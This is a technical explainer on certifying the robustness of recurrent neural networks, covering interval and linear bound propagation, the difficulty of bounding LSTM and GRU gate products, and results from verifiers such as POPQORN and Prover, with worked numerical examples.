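# Certified Robustness for Gated Recurrent Networks, Attention Models and Machine Translation

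## What is a certified bound, and how is one computed for a plain recurrent network?

Certified robustness is the part of neural network verification concerned with proofs about small changes to an input. A trained network is a fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so in principle one can prove things about it, as one can about a computer program, but it is hard to decide what to prove. Bollig (2026) points out in *Verification of Neural Networks* that it is extremely hard to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog. It is easy, however, to state mathematically that a slightly altered picture should get the same label as the original. This is a robustness property, and a proof of it for a particular input is a certificate.

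Researchers developed most certification methods on image classifiers, which are feed-forward networks, meaning that data passes through each layer once. Language and speech are sequences, and the models for them are built differently. A plain recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time and keeps a vector, the hidden state, which it updates by the same formula at every step. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) adds a second vector, the cell state. It also has gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current input and the previous state and control how much the cell keeps, takes in and passes on. A GRU (gated recurrent unit) works similarly but has one state vector and fewer gates. Attention, the main component of transformer models, doesn't use a running state. For each position in the sequence, it takes a weighted average of vectors from other positions, with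 larger weights where the vectors match better. An encoder-decoder model, typically used for machine translation, has an encoder that turns a source sentence into vectors and a decoder that produces an output sentence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with each token serving as input for the next.

The plain recurrent classifier is the easiest of these to bound, and the methods for the others extend what works there.

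### The property and the proof

Suppose a network sorts spoken commands into classes. Its input is a sequence of vectors x̄₁, …, x̄ₘ, one for each frame of sound. It outputs a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

The perturbation set contains all the changed inputs that the certificate must cover. Most work on recurrent networks lets each xₜ lie anywhere within a distance ε of the original x̄ₜ. The distance comes from one of the ℓp norms: ℓ∞ limits the change in each coordinate separately, while ℓ₂ is ordinary Euclidean length. The set can also be lopsided. Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019), in *POPQORN*, sometimes held every element of the sequence fixed except one, which shows how sensitive the answer is to that element. (Swapping one word for another makes a perturbation set of a rather different shape.)

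The margin is the score of the correct class minus the score of a rival class. The network is robust on the perturbation set if the margin over every rival stays positive throughout the set. Because the set has infinitely many members, testing them one by one cannot prove robustness. A verifier instead computes a certified bound, here a number that provably lies below the margin over the whole set. If this bound is positive for every rival, the network is robust on the set.

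If the lower bound on the margin is negative, the input may or may not be robust. Verifiers of this type are sound but incomplete, meaning their proofs are always right but they may fail to certify robust inputs. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, give an invented example. The verifier has a lower limit of 0.18 on the correct class's score and an upper limit of 0.21 on the best rival's, so it cannot rule out a change of answer. It then splits the range of a single neuron at zero and treats the two halves as separate problems, which tightens the bounds without changing the network. The limits become 0.23 against 0.19 in one half and 0.27 against 0.17 in the other, so the verifier can certify the input.

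Other verifiers are complete, meaning that they always reach the right verdict given enough time. They often use this kind of splitting, but they can be very slow. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) report in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that Reluplex, an early complete verifier, could take several hours on one input to a network with 300 neurons.

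### Certificates and attacks

An attack searches the perturbation set, usually using gradients, for one input that changes the model's answer.

The true robust radius is the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. A successful attack at size ε gives an upper limit of ε on this radius, while a certificate at size ε gives a lower limit, because it shows that no perturbation up to that size can change the answer. The largest size at which the verifier succeeds is the certified radius, and the true radius lies between it and the size of the smallest successful attack.

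A failed attack is sometimes decent evidence of robustness, but it is not proof. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 8 that withstood a gradient attack with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. Exhaustive search found a perturbation within the same size limit that made the network misclassify it as a 2. Practical tools use both attacks and bounds. The pipeline described in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) starts with an attack, because a counterexample settles the question with little computation. It computes bounds if the attack fails, and splits the problem only if the bounds are inconclusive.

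The range from −1 to 1 is a certified bound on the output of any tanh neuron, but it is almost always too loose to be useful. Papers tend to use "non-trivial" loosely, for any certified radius clearly above zero, or "non-vacuous" for any result that beats a constant guess. Gowal and colleagues met the second standard in 2018 on a downscaled version of the ImageNet photo collection. Their verified error rate at a perturbation of 1/255 was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for a constant classifier. The certified rate, which is the share of test inputs for which the verifier succeeds at a given perturbation size, was therefore about 6%. This was a real advance at the time, but too low to justify deploying a system. In the stricter sense that matters in practice, a non-trivial bound is tight enough to prove the property for a useful share of inputs at a perturbation size that matters.

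### Intervals through a plain recurrent cell

The plain recurrent cell is one formula:

hₜ = tanh(W hₜ₋₁ + U xₜ + b)

W and U are matrices and b is a vector, all fixed after training. The function tanh is S-shaped and maps each coordinate to a value between −1 and 1. The class scores are a linear function of the final state.

Because the formula is the same at each step, one can simply write the steps out one after another. This is unrolling. It turns a recurrent network on a sequence of length m into a feed-forward network with m layers that share their weights, except that a fresh input vector enters at every layer. Methods for feed-forward networks then mostly carry over. (It also explains a confusing habit in the literature: the "layers" of Ko and colleagues' recurrent networks are time steps.)

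The simplest such method is interval bound propagation, which gives every neuron a lower and an upper limit and passes these limits forward through the network. For the linear part of a step, Gowal and colleagues write the intervals as a centre μ and a radius r. The new centre is Wμ + b and the new radius is |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value. Because tanh is increasing, the verifier applies it to the two endpoints of each interval. The whole computation takes about as much work as running the network twice.

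Take the smallest possible example, a single neuron with

hₜ = tanh(0.8 hₜ₋₁ + xₜ), h₀ = 0, and each xₜ within 0.1 of zero.

After one step, h₁ lies within ±tanh(0.1), or about ±0.0997. At the second step, the quantity inside the tanh lies within ±(0.8 × 0.0997 + 0.1), or about ±0.180, so h₂ lies within about ±0.178. These intervals are exact because the network can reach their endpoints. The cell is monotone, meaning that a larger input or previous state always gives a larger new state, so the extremes occur when both inputs are +0.1 or both are −0.1.

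Suppose class A scores 0.3 + 3h₂ and class B scores 2h₂, so that A wins on the clean input. If the verifier bounds the scores separately, A's lower bound is −0.234 and B's upper bound is 0.356, so it cannot certify the input. But A scores lowest when h₂ is negative and B scores highest when h₂ is positive, so these extremes cannot occur together. The margin, A's score minus B's, is 0.3 + h₂, which is never below 0.122, so the input is robust. For this reason Gowal and colleagues fold the subtraction into the last layer and bound the margin directly, and Zhang and colleagues recommend the same.

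### Lines instead of intervals

That small failure is typical of interval arithmetic, which discards information about how quantities depend on one another. Linear bound propagation keeps much of that information. It encloses each tanh between two straight lines, then substitutes backwards until the lower bound on the margin is a linear function of the inputs alone. Zhang and colleagues' version is called CROWN, and DeepPoly is closely related. Ko and colleagues extended the method to recurrent networks, and the derivation below follows theirs for two time steps.

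The values inside the tanh are y₁ = W h₀ + U x₁ + b and y₂ = W h₁ + U x₂ + b, so h₁ = tanh(y₁) and h₂ = tanh(y₂). The margin is M = g·h₂ + c, where the vector g and the number c come from subtracting the rival class's output weights from those of the correct class.

The verifier first needs a range for every coordinate of y₁ and y₂. It can compute each range with interval arithmetic, or get a tighter one by running the full procedure below on that coordinate instead of the margin.

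Over each range it then picks an upper and a lower line for tanh. The curve bends upward to the left of zero (convex) and downward to the right (concave), which gives Zhang and colleagues three cases:

- If the range is entirely positive, any tangent line within the range lies above the curve, and the chord joining the two ends lies below it.
- If the range is entirely negative, the roles swap: the chord is the upper line and a tangent the lower one.
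- If the range straddles zero, the upper line starts at the left end of the curve and touches the curve at a point to the right of zero. The lower line is the mirror image, from the right end to a point left of zero. If the touching point would fall outside the range, the chord takes the line's place.

Newer tools use the freedom in choosing this line. In *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions*, Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) start from any slope s and shift the line up until it lies on or above the curve across the whole range. The required height is the largest value of tanh(v) − sv on the range. This maximum can only occur at an endpoint or where the curve has slope s, which for tanh means v = ±artanh(√(1 − s)), so a few evaluations are enough to find it. Since every slope gives a valid line, an optimiser can adjust the slopes to tighten the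 final bound while keeping it sound.

With the lines in hand, the verifier works backwards from M. It wants a lower bound on M, so wherever a coordinate of h₂ has a positive weight in g it substitutes the lower line. Where the weight is negative it substitutes the upper line, because multiplying by a negative number turns an upper limit into a lower one. This gives

M ≥ A₂·y₂ + constant

where each entry of A₂ is a weight from g times the slope of the chosen line, and the intercepts go into the constant. Replacing y₂ by its definition gives

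M ≥ (A₂W)·h₁ + (A₂U)·x₂ + constant.

This has the same form as the starting point, with h₁ now playing the part of h₂. So the verifier repeats the move, choosing a line for each coordinate of h₁ by the sign of its entry in A₂W, and ends with

M ≥ w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂ + constant, where w₁ = A₁U and w₂ = A₂U.

The initial state h₀ is fixed, so its contribution is part of the constant. A longer sequence only requires more rounds of the same substitution.

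What remains is to minimise a linear function over a ball, and that has a formula. If xₜ may move by at most ε in the ℓp norm, then wₜ·xₜ can fall below its clean value by at most ε‖wₜ‖_q, where ‖·‖_q is the dual norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1. For ℓ∞ perturbations the dual norm is the sum of the absolute values of the weights; for ℓ₂ it is Euclidean length again. The certified bound is therefore

M ≥ w₁·x̄₁ + w₂·x̄₂ − ε(‖w₁‖_q + ‖w₂‖_q) + constant.

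Reversing every choice of line gives an upper bound in the same way.

In the single-neuron example, the lines at the second step have slope 0.992 and miss the origin by about 0.0005. The lines at the first step are even closer to the curve. Back-substitution gives h₂ ≥ 0.792x₁ + 0.992x₂ − 0.0005, so h₂ ≥ −0.1789, while the exact answer was −0.1778. The linear bound is slightly looser than the one from plain intervals here because straight lines cannot follow a curve exactly and this example has no dependencies for them to preserve.

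The method is also slower. Computing a tight range for each neuron at each step requires a separate backward pass, and Zhang and colleagues give the total as m²n³ operations, up to a constant factor, for m layers of n neurons each. In a recurrent network, m is the sequence length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of operations.

### Searching for the radius

For a fixed ε, this procedure either certifies robustness or leaves the question open. The largest ε it can certify is hard to solve for directly, because a larger perturbation widens the ranges, which changes the slopes and intercepts of the lines. Zhang and colleagues, and later Ko and colleagues, therefore use binary search. They start from some ε, increase it if the verifier succeeds and decrease it if the verifier fails, and stop when the gap between the last success and the last failure is small enough.

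In the two-class example, the linear bounds succeed at 0.1, fail at 0.2, succeed at 0.15 and fail at 0.175, and the search converges to a certified radius of about 0.170. Solving this small example exactly gives a true robust radius of about 0.173, so at ε = 0.172 the network is robust but the linear verifier cannot prove it. The input x₁ = x₂ = −0.18 changes the answer, so the radius is at most 0.18. In real networks, the gap is almost always larger.

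### Two neurons with a shared input

The intervals above were exact because the cell had one neuron. With two neurons, they can already be too wide. Suppose both neurons equal tanh(x₁), which lies within ±0.1. Their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic treats them as unrelated and bounds their difference by ±0.2.

In a recurrent network this error does not stay where it arose, since the next step takes the inflated intervals as its input. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts*, give a very clean example. It has no tanh at all, so every bit of looseness comes from lost dependence. Call the two neurons p and q, and let both receive half of the same input xₜ, which lies within ±ε:

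pₜ = 0.6(pₜ₋₁ + qₜ₋₁) + 0.5xₜ

qₜ = 0.6(qₜ₋₁ − pₜ₋₁) + 0.5xₜ

Both neurons start at zero. After one step they are equal, each 0.5x₁. At the second step the old values cancel in q, which leaves q₂ = 0.5x₂, with a true radius of 0.5ε. Interval arithmetic misses the cancellation, adds the two radii and reports 1.1ε. At the third step that excess enters the intervals of both neurons. In units of ε, the radii develop like this:

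| Step | Interval radius (both neurons) | True radius of p | True radius of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.82 | 1.46 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 13.0 | 2.51 | 2.10 |
| 20 | 93.3 | 2.92 | 2.58 |

The true state stays in a small region because each step shrinks the old state by about 15%, but the interval radius after t steps is 2.5(1.2ᵗ − 1)ε, which grows without limit. Numerical analysts have called this the wrapping effect since the 1960s. Each step rotates the set of possible states, and the verifier has to draw a new upright box around the rotated set. The growth depends on the minus sign. Xie and Alanwar prove that intervals lose no precision from step to step in a linear recurrence whose weights are all non-negative, but training rarely produces such weights unless someone imposes them.

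Linear bound propagation gives an exact bound for this example. Working back from q₂, it gets the terms 0.6q₁ and −0.6p₁, then substitutes 0.5x₁ for both q₁ and p₁, so the terms cancel before it takes any worst case.

Once the tanh is included, however, errors in linear bounds also compound over time steps. The upper and lower lines that bound each tanh have a gap between them, which is widest when the input range straddles zero. A gap at an early step passes through W repeatedly before reaching the output, and it also widens the ranges that the verifier uses to draw later lines. Lin and Hong tested how hard this looseness is to repair, using CIFAR-10 images (small colour photographs) cut into sequences and tanh networks with 16 hidden neurons. For each of 50 test images, they raised ε until the linear bounds failed. Splitting a few influential neurons then restored the certificate for 35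 of the 50 images when the sequences had 8 steps, but for only 16 when they had 32. Ko and colleagues report a similar pattern for plain networks with 32 hidden neurons. The average certified ℓ∞ radius dropped from 0.019 at 4 steps to 0.008 at 14, while the smallest perturbation their attack could find stayed between 0.24 and 0.29.

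## Why are gated cells harder to bound than plain ones?

In a plain recurrent cell, the only nonlinear operation is tanh, whose graph is a curve that a verifier can enclose between two lines. A gated cell also multiplies gates by states, and both depend on the input, which Ko and colleagues call "cross-nonlinearity". The graph of such a product is a surface, so the verifier needs planes instead of lines, and good planes are much harder to find.

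### The cross terms

An LSTM computes three gates and a candidate (the new information it might store), then updates its cell state c and hidden state h. As before, W multiplies the previous hidden state and U the input. The superscripts only label the weights.

fₜ = σ(Wᶠhₜ₋₁ + Uᶠxₜ + bᶠ) (forget gate)

iₜ = σ(Wⁱhₜ₋₁ + Uⁱxₜ + bⁱ) (input gate)

oₜ = σ(Wᵒhₜ₋₁ + Uᵒxₜ + bᵒ) (output gate)

gₜ = tanh(Wᵍhₜ₋₁ + Uᵍxₜ + bᵍ) (candidate)

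cₜ = **fₜ ⊙ cₜ₋₁** + **iₜ ⊙ gₜ**

hₜ = **oₜ ⊙ tanh(cₜ)**

The function σ is the sigmoid, which is S-shaped like tanh but runs from 0 to 1. The operator ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Bold type marks the cross terms, the products in which both factors vary with the input.

Merrill (2019), in *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, writes the GRU in a form equivalent to this one:

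zₜ = σ(Wᶻhₜ₋₁ + Uᶻxₜ + bᶻ) (update gate)

rₜ = σ(Wʳhₜ₋₁ + Uʳxₜ + bʳ) (reset gate)

uₜ = tanh(Wᵘ(**rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁**) + Uᵘxₜ + bᵘ) (candidate)

hₜ = **zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁** + **(1 − zₜ) ⊙ uₜ**

(Names vary. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) calls r the forget gate.)

GRU and LSTM cells both have three cross terms per neuron and time step, but they differ in how large the factors can get. Merrill points out that a GRU's state stays between −1 and 1, while an LSTM's cell state can grow without limit. Each step can add almost 1 to the cell state c, so if c starts at zero, the tightest bound that holds for all weights after t steps is |c| < t.

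Gated cells are harder to bound than plain ones because they multiply gates by states, and multiplying two uncertain values can magnify the uncertainty. If a forget gate lies between 0.88 and 0.92 and a cell state between 4.9 and 5.1, their product lies between 4.31 and 4.69. The gate shrinks the state by about a tenth, yet the interval grows from ±0.1 to ±0.19 because the state multiplies the gate's uncertainty by about 5. The next step's gates depend on this state, so their intervals widen too.

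Xie and Alanwar encountered an extreme form of this growth. They re-checked earlier results with outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up so that the interval also covers the computer's rounding error. They deliberately left out their GRU and LSTM intervals. Those runs had about 1,460 unperturbed positions around one perturbed token, and over that length the gates magnify the tiny rounding margins until no certificate holds. They write that a rigorous version would have to enclose the unperturbed run by using contraction, the tendency of nearby runs to converge.

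### From lines to planes

Let v be a gate's pre-activation, the weighted sum inside its sigmoid, and let s stand for the other quantity in the product. Every cross term in an LSTM then has one of two forms:

σ(v)·s or σ(v)·tanh(s)

The verifier has a range for v and a range for s, which together make a rectangle. It needs a lower plane Av + Bs + C that stays below the surface over the whole rectangle, and an upper plane that stays above it.

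Chords and tangents work for tanh because the curve bends one way on each side of zero. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, show that the surface σ(v)·s has no region where it bends only one way. The determinant of its matrix of second derivatives is −(σ(v)(1 − σ(v)))², which is negative everywhere, so the surface curves upwards in one direction and downwards in another at every point. The surface σ(v)·tanh(s) is also neither convex nor concave. Finding its best lower plane means solving for six unknowns at once (three coefficients, the two coordinates of a point on the surface and a multiplier for the constraint), with no closed-form solution.

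Some of the gap between the planes is unavoidable. Du, Ji and colleagues (2021) prove in *Cert-RNN* that the gap between two parallel planes enclosing a product p·q must be at least half the product of the widths of the two ranges. If p runs from 0.3 to 0.7 and q from 0.4 to 0.6, the gap is at least 0.4 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.04. This gap arises because both factors vary at once. If p were fixed, the product would be linear in q and the gap would vanish.

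An easy way to bound this formula is to put lines around σ and tanh, then planes around their product. Du and colleagues built that version first and then replaced it. By their account, stacking the relaxations triples the error for σ(v)·tanh(s) and doubles it for σ(v)·s, so the better verifiers enclose each surface in a single step.

Once it has the planes, the verifier works backwards much as it does for a plain cell. Ko and colleagues first bound each coordinate of the last hidden state by a plane in two variables, the output gate's pre-activation and the cell state. They then write the cell state as the sum of its two products and bound each product by a plane. The resulting bound is linear in xₜ, hₜ₋₁ and cₜ₋₁, so the verifier carries two state vectors back to the previous step instead of the one it carries for a plain cell.

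### How verifiers find the planes

Valid planes always exist, because the largest and smallest values of the surface on the rectangle give two horizontal ones, but these are no better than interval bounds. Ko and colleagues look for tilted planes by treating the search as a constrained optimisation problem and running gradient descent on the coefficients. Ryou and colleagues say this search is slow and is not guaranteed to converge or find the best plane. It also has to run twice for every LSTM neuron.

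Ryou and colleagues' own verifier, Prover, replaces the search with two steps. First it draws 100 random points (vₖ, sₖ) from the rectangle. Writing f for the surface, it looks for the lower plane that solves

minimise Σₖ [f(vₖ, sₖ) − (Avₖ + Bsₖ + C)], subject to Avₖ + Bsₖ + C ≤ f(vₖ, sₖ) for every k.

The values f(vₖ, sₖ) are constants, so this is a linear program in the unknowns A, B and C, and a standard solver handles it quickly.

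The resulting plane may be unsound, because it can rise above the surface between the sampled points. Prover's second step corrects this by computing Δ, the smallest value of f(v, s) − (Av + Bs + C) over the whole rectangle, and adding it to C. If the plane rises above the surface anywhere, Δ is negative, and adding it lowers the plane until it just touches the surface.

The repair is only as good as the value of Δ, so Prover computes it exactly. For σ(v)·tanh(s), the minimum can occur in just a few places:

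- at one of the four corners
- on an edge where v is constant, at a point where 1 − tanh²(s) = B/σ(v)
- on an edge where s is constant, at a point where σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) = A/tanh(s)
- inside the rectangle, where both derivatives vanish, which leads to a fourth-degree equation in σ(v)

Prover evaluates the difference at all of these points and takes the smallest value. For σ(v)·s it has fewer points to check, because a saddle has no minimum in its interior. As the number of samples grows, the plane approaches the one with the least volume between it and the surface.

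Du and colleagues derive formulas instead of searching. They distinguish nine cases for σ(v)·tanh(s), according to the signs of the two ranges, and three for σ(v)·s. In each case, they compute the slopes from values at the corners and from points of tangency. Their upper and lower planes must be parallel because they describe the set of possible states as a zonotope (a centre plus a list of error terms that neurons can share), which allows only one slope in each direction.

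### A cell where the best planes fail

Ryou and colleagues demonstrate Prover on one LSTM cell with two neurons, no earlier state, and a single input x between −1.2 and 1.2. In the first neuron, the pre-activations of all the gates and of the candidate equal v₁ = x. In the second they equal v₂ = 0.5x + 1. Each neuron therefore computes

c = σ(v)·tanh(v) and h = σ(v)·tanh(c).

The second class is correct, so the verifier has to prove that h₂ − h₁ > 0. This is true, since evaluating the formulas directly gives a minimum margin of about 0.10, at x = 1.2.

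Prover's linear programs and shifts produce these planes, here with the equal pre-activations already merged:

h₂ ≥ 0.04v₂ + 0.46c₂ + 0.01 and c₂ ≥ 0.34v₂ + 0.09

h₁ ≤ −0.09v₁ + 0.66c₁ + 0.14 and c₁ ≤ 0.34v₁ + 0.25

Substituting back to x gives a lower bound on the margin that falls as x grows and reaches −0.11 at x = 1.2 (−0.10 with the rounded coefficients above), so the verifier cannot certify the cell. The paper gives the range of c₂ as −0.79 to 0.62, but the upper limit must be a slip, because c₂ reaches 0.77 at x = 1.2. The planes still hold over the range that the cell actually covers.

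These planes are the best possible by Ryou and colleagues' criterion, which is the average gap over a whole rectangle. That average gives no extra weight to x = 1.2, where the bound determines whether the proof succeeds. It also includes combinations that never occur, because a neuron's input gate and candidate always have the same pre-activation in this cell, so the cell uses only the diagonal of their rectangle. At x = 1.2, most of the loss comes from the second neuron, where the lower plane for c₂ gives 0.63 and the true value is 0.77.

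Prover then refines the bound by cutting each rectangle along its two diagonals into four triangles. It solves the linear program again with samples from each triangle, still requiring every plane to hold over the full rectangle. Together with the original plane, this gives five candidates. Any weighted average of valid lower planes is also a valid lower plane if the weights are non-negative and sum to one, so gradient descent can adjust the weights to raise the final margin. It stops as soon as the margin is positive.

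For h₂ the five candidates turn out to be only two different planes, the original one and 0.13v₂ + 0.63c₂ − 0.17. The optimiser gives the newcomer 69% of the weight, which results in

h₂ ≥ 0.10v₂ + 0.58c₂ − 0.11.

At x = 1.2, where the proof failed, the true value of h₂ is 0.54. Using the true c₂, the old plane gives 0.43 and the new one gives 0.49. The new plane is worse at x = −1.2, where it gives about 0.06 against the old plane's 0.13, but the margin there is large enough to allow this. Similar changes to the other neurons raise the bound on the margin to 0.01, so the cell is certifiably robust.

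Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, try to pick better planes from the start. Their verifier, DeepPrism, minimises a weighted sum of the distance between the planes at the centre of the rectangle and a penalty for tilt, which adds up how far each plane's corners lie above or below its centre. They fault Prover for solving for the upper and lower planes separately, but their own objective is a sum of one part for each plane, with no constraint linking the two, so solving for both together gives the same planes as solving for each alone. DeepPrism's better results more likely come from the tilt penalty, perhaps because flatter planes pass on less of the uncertainty from earlier steps. Most of the difference disappears when both verifiers use several planes with learned weights.

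### The reset gate puts a product inside the tanh

All of these plane-finding methods were worked out in detail for LSTMs. Each LSTM pre-activation is a linear function of xₜ and hₜ₋₁, so the verifier doesn't need to relax anything before the sigmoid or tanh.

In a GRU, the candidate's pre-activation contains Wᵘ(rₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁). The verifier must therefore bound every product of reset gate and state with planes, and propagate these planes through Wᵘ, before it has a range over which to relax the tanh. Since Wᵘ mixes all the neurons, the bounds on each candidate neuron accumulate slack from every product. With 32 neurons and weights of average size 0.2, a gap of 0.04 between the bounds on each product becomes a gap of about 0.26 in the pre-activation.

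The LSTM also has some nesting, because tanh(cₜ) acts on a sum of two products that the verifier has already relaxed. But both products belong to the same neuron, so the slack does not spread to other neurons within that step.

### The update gate mixes with weights that sum to one

The last line of the GRU takes a weighted average of the old state h and the candidate u, with weights z and 1 − z. Suppose that for some neuron the verifier has these ranges:

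z in [0.3, 0.7], h in [0.4, 0.6], u in [0.5, 0.7].

The simplest approach bounds the two products separately. The product z·h lies in [0.12, 0.42] and (1 − z)·u lies in [0.15, 0.49], so their sum lies in [0.27, 0.91]. This interval is too wide, because a weighted average of two numbers between 0.4 and 0.7 must also lie between 0.4 and 0.7. The weights should sum to 1, but the lower bound uses 0.3 for both, which sum to 0.6, and the upper bound uses 0.7 for both, which sum to 1.4.

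If the update is rewritten as u + z(h − u), z appears only once. The difference h − u lies in [−0.3, 0.1], its product with z in [−0.21, 0.07], and the total in [0.29, 0.77]. This interval is narrower but still too wide, because u now appears twice and interval arithmetic treats the two copies as unrelated.

If z, h and u can vary independently, the exact range is [0.43, 0.67]. The average always increases with h and with u, and for given h and u it is linear in z. The minimum therefore occurs with h and u at their lower ends, and the maximum with h and u at their upper ends. In each case z is at one of its two ends, so four evaluations are enough to find the range.

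Linear bounds reach the same answer even if the verifier handles the two products separately. Since z − 0.3 and h − 0.4 are never negative, neither is their product, and multiplying it out gives

z·h ≥ 0.4z + 0.3h − 0.12.

In the same way,

(1 − z)·u ≥ 0.5(1 − z) + 0.3u − 0.15.

Adding the two lower planes gives 0.23 − 0.1z + 0.3h + 0.3u. Most of the dependence on z has cancelled, and the minimum over the three ranges is 0.43, which equals the true minimum. The corresponding upper planes add up to 0.31 − 0.1z + 0.3h + 0.3u, with a maximum of 0.67.

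In a real GRU, z, h and u are not independent, because the gate and the candidate both depend on the previous state, and h is one coordinate of that state. Suppose that in this neuron z rises with h, so that z = 2h − 0.5. Then z = 0.7 never occurs together with h = 0.4, the combination that gave the lower limit of 0.43, so the true range is even narrower.

| How the verifier treats the update | Range | Width |
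|---|---|---|
| Intervals, z and 1 − z unrelated | [0.27, 0.91] | 0.64 |
| Intervals, rewritten as u + z(h − u) | [0.29, 0.77] | 0.48 |
| Exact, with z, h and u independent | [0.43, 0.67] | 0.24 |
| Exact, with z = 2h − 0.5 | [0.47, 0.63] | 0.16 |

Intervals have no way to express a relation like z = 2h − 0.5. Linear bounds do: substituting it into the two expressions above gives 0.47 and 0.63, which is again exact. This example is kinder than a trained network, where z depends on all the coordinates of the previous state through a sigmoid, so the verifier can only enclose the relation approximately. (The softmax in attention has the same sum-to-one constraint, with many weights instead of two.)

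### How easily does the LSTM method extend to GRUs?

Ryou and colleagues tested their method only on LSTMs but say it "can be easily extended to other architectures", such as the GRU. They are right if the aim is only a sound verifier. The products r ⊙ h and z ⊙ h both have the form σ(v)·s. Because 1 − σ(v) = σ(−v), the remaining product is σ(−v)·tanh(s), which is the other LSTM surface with v reversed. The sampling, linear program, shift, learned weights and back-substitution all carry over. The reset gate only adds a round of relaxation before the candidate. Ko and colleagues had already derived GRU bounds for their own method in an appendix.

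Tight bounds take more work. Separate planes for z ⊙ h and (1 − z) ⊙ u do share the variable v, so some of the dependence cancels, as it did in the example. But Prover would choose the two planes in separate linear programs, neither of which takes the other product into account, and each plane would bring its own gap. The natural remedy is to enclose the whole update at once, as a function of three variables:

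F(v, h, s) = σ(v)·h + (1 − σ(v))·tanh(s)

The lower bound then has the form Av + Bh + Cs + D. The linear program gains a fourth unknown, and the samples come from a three-dimensional box.

The shift needs a new calculation, which turns out to be manageable. For fixed v and s, the difference between F and the linear bound is itself linear in h, so its minimum lies at one end of h's range. With h set to that end and p = σ(v), a minimum in the interior of the remaining rectangle must satisfy

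(h·p(1 − p) − A)² = p²(1 − p)² − C·p²(1 − p).

As in the LSTM case, this is a fourth-degree equation in p, and the edges give simpler equations. An exact repair like Prover's therefore also works for the GRU's update.

The refinement step would need a different way of dividing the region, because two diagonals cut a rectangle into four triangles but don't divide a box as neatly. The obvious choice is to cut the box into smaller boxes. This may even work better, because Lin and colleagues found that on LSTMs, four rectangles certified clearly more inputs than four triangles when the perturbation was large.

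## What has been certified for LSTMs, and has a GRU ever been among them?

Researchers have certified LSTMs with up to four layers of 256 neurons, usually over sequences of no more than about 15 steps. The inputs are mostly handwritten digits, short speech recordings, motion data and reviews. GRUs have been certified since 2023, although the paper with those results also reports an attack that should be impossible if its certificates are right.

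### POPQORN and the price of gates

In 2019, Ko and colleagues published POPQORN, the first verifier with guarantees for LSTMs. Their main test used MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. They cut each image into 4, 7 or 14 slices, fed the network one slice per step, and let every pixel change by up to ε. For networks with 32 hidden neurons, the table compares the average certified radius with the average size of the changes their attack needed to succeed.

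| Steps | Cell | Certified radius | Attack radius | Attack ÷ certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | plain | 0.0190 | 0.2561 | 13 |
| 4 | LSTM | 0.0202 | 0.2546 | 13 |
| 7 | plain | 0.0131 | 0.2424 | 19 |
| 7 | LSTM | 0.0165 | 0.2635 | 16 |
| 14 | plain | 0.0083 | 0.2891 | 35 |
| 14 | LSTM | 0.0099 | 0.3148 | 32 |

Judging by these numbers, the gates hardly loosen the bounds. This is surprising given how awkward the cross terms are to bound, but the perturbations here are small. Halving both ranges in a product cuts the gap between its bounding planes to a quarter, and the gap between tanh and its bounding lines shrinks at least as fast. At these radii, neither kind of gap dominates.

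The number of steps matters much more. The LSTM's certified radius halves between 4 and 14 steps, although cutting an image into more slices doesn't enlarge the set of allowed perturbations. The attack also needs larger changes at 14 steps than at 4. Most of the drop therefore probably comes from looser bounds, though the networks were trained separately and may differ in other ways. Ko and colleagues also estimated the true radius, without any guarantee, from the steepest gradients they found near each input. For the LSTM, this estimate is about 4 times the certified radius at 4 steps and 12 times at 14.

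The main difficulty the gates add is computing time. On 16 GPUs, POPQORN took about 4 hours to process 1,000 inputs to an LSTM with 4 steps. With 14 steps it took a day, or about 23 minutes of GPU time per input. All the experiments on plain networks could run in about 10 hours on a single GPU. The difference comes largely from POPQORN's slow search for planes.

Ko and colleagues also used certified radii to find which parts of an input matter most. In an LSTM that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, they let only one word's vector change at a time. In their two examples, "name" and "mountain" were among the three words with the smallest radii, which seems sensible. In a similar test on pen strokes, later points had larger radii than earlier ones. They concluded that late points have less influence on the shape of the digit.

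Ryou and colleagues found the same pattern on image slices but attributed it to errors in the bounds, which pass through more steps before reaching the output when the slice is early. Both effects are probably present, so a small certified radius may mean that the network is sensitive to a word, or only that the word comes early in the sentence.

### Prover on digits, speech and motion

Ryou and colleagues tested Prover with a single plane per product and with several planes combined by learned weights. They compared it with POPQORN on an LSTM with 32 hidden neurons and 7 slices per image, using only ten images because POPQORN was so slow. POPQORN took an average of 2,160 seconds per image to find the certified radius for changes to the first slice. Prover took 65 seconds with single planes and 348 with learned weights, and its certified radii were larger than POPQORN's for every slice.

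They then let all slices change at once by up to 0.01 and tried to certify 100 images that the network classified correctly.

| Steps | Neurons per layer | Layers | Certified, single planes | Certified, learned weights | Seconds, learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 1 | 89% | 91% | 14.5 |
| 4 | 32 | 2 | 73% | 92% | 29.1 |
| 4 | 32 | 3 | 65% | 95% | 43.1 |
| 4 | 64 | 1 | 92% | 93% | 27.0 |
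| 4 | 128 | 1 | 95% | 95% | 52.4 |
| 7 | 32 | 1 | 56% | 63% | 32.1 |

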